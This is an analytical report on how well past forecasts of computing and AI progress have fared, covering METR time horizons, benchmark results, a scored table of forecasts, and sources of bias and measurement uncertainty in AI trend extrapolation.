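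Some expectations were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, if developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning and larger training runs worked well. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but that the large jump had not occurred.

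Horizons also predict performance on METR's kind of task much better than performance in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon for the best model in September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios imply a horizon of about 12 minutes for internal tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When Naam compared the same models, the gaps narrowed to 33-fold and 41-fold.

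Naam's comparison is strong evidence that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean AI can do any job of that length, but weaker evidence that the trend itself was wrong. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and METR warns that horizons differ widely between kinds of work. The 26.7-hour figure was also converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured directly.

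### Scores for the main forecasts

In the table, "response" means how strongly performance responds to the input.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Outcome | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, components per chip in 1975 | 1965 | 65,000 | about half as many | rate slightly too high |
| Moore, doubling time of chip complexity | 1975 | 2 years | 1.9 years for microprocessors | very small |
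| Chip roadmap, 8 nm half-pitch | about 2021 | 2028 | now expected in 2033 | input growth |
| Operations per joule, tenfold gain by 2028 | 2021 | 65% chance | about 2.9-fold so far | not yet due |
| OpenAI's compute trend, extended to March 2023 | 2018 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | input growth |
| OpenAI, GPT-4's final loss | early in training | curve from smaller models | close match | very small |
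| 2025 survey, FrontierMath, end of 2025 | around the start of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | very small |
| 2025 survey, Cybench, end of 2025 | around the start of 2025 | 62% | 82% | trend not extrapolated |
| 2025 survey, SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | around the start of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | unclear |
| 2025 survey, revenue of three AI companies | around the start of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | starting figure and growth |
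| AI researchers, major open maths problem | 2024 | about 2054 | 2026 | response |
| Todd, FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | response |
| Todd, LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 2025 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 | response |
| Most LEAP forecasters, 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 2025 | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 | response |
| Cotra, 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | about 12 hours by February | too few long tasks to score |
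| AI 2027, pace of measurable progress | 2025 | 100% | about 75% | pace too fast |

### Why the AI record is hard to interpret

Todd's list is biased towards forecasts that were too low, because some of the forecasts on it were not yet due. A forecast for the end of 2026 is clearly too low as soon as the actual figure passes it, but nobody can call it too high until the year is over. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high.

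The survey for 2025 avoids this problem because every question had the same deadline. Of its seven forecasts for benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, three were too low, two were almost exact and two were too high, including the one for public worry about technology. But its respondents expected faster progress than most people do, so a broader group might have given lower forecasts.

The AI forecasts also cover nearly the same two years. If one change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, made performance respond more strongly to compute, many forecasts would have missed together. Ten misses with a shared cause are much weaker evidence of a general bias than ten misses from different decades.

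Selection bias also makes it hard to judge how well forecasts have fared. People are more likely to write about an old forecast when the outcome surprised them, and companies have more reason to publish a prediction that succeeded. Nobody knows how many developers predicted a model's loss incorrectly and didn't report it.

Forecasters also often give ranges that are too narrow. Carlini (2025) asked people for 90% intervals on questions about AI's progress up to 2027. On one question about programming contests, the intervals were so narrow and so different that no value could fall within more than half of them. Respondents were similarly overconfident throughout the survey.

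Benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach 100%. With FrontierMath at 94%, another year of rapid progress could add at most 6 points. METR has had to replace tasks for the same reason. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

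New tasks can change the trend that forecasters extrapolate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the estimated growth from tenfold a year to 17-fold, although the models were the same. The times humans need for the tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

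When the tasks stay the same, the trend in METR's time horizons is less sensitive to errors in human completion times than the individual horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about those times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A possible bias from giving harder tasks to more skilled people remains untested. If METR did this, those tasks would seem too short, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

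Even if the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles at a steady rate, the difficulty of those tasks may not rise steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fits one line through both ranges treats the two increases as equal achievements.

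These changes directly affect longer-term forecasts. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5, partly because METR had revised its measure. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models and a lower estimate of the horizon required also contributed to the earlier date, so only part of the change reflected faster progress.
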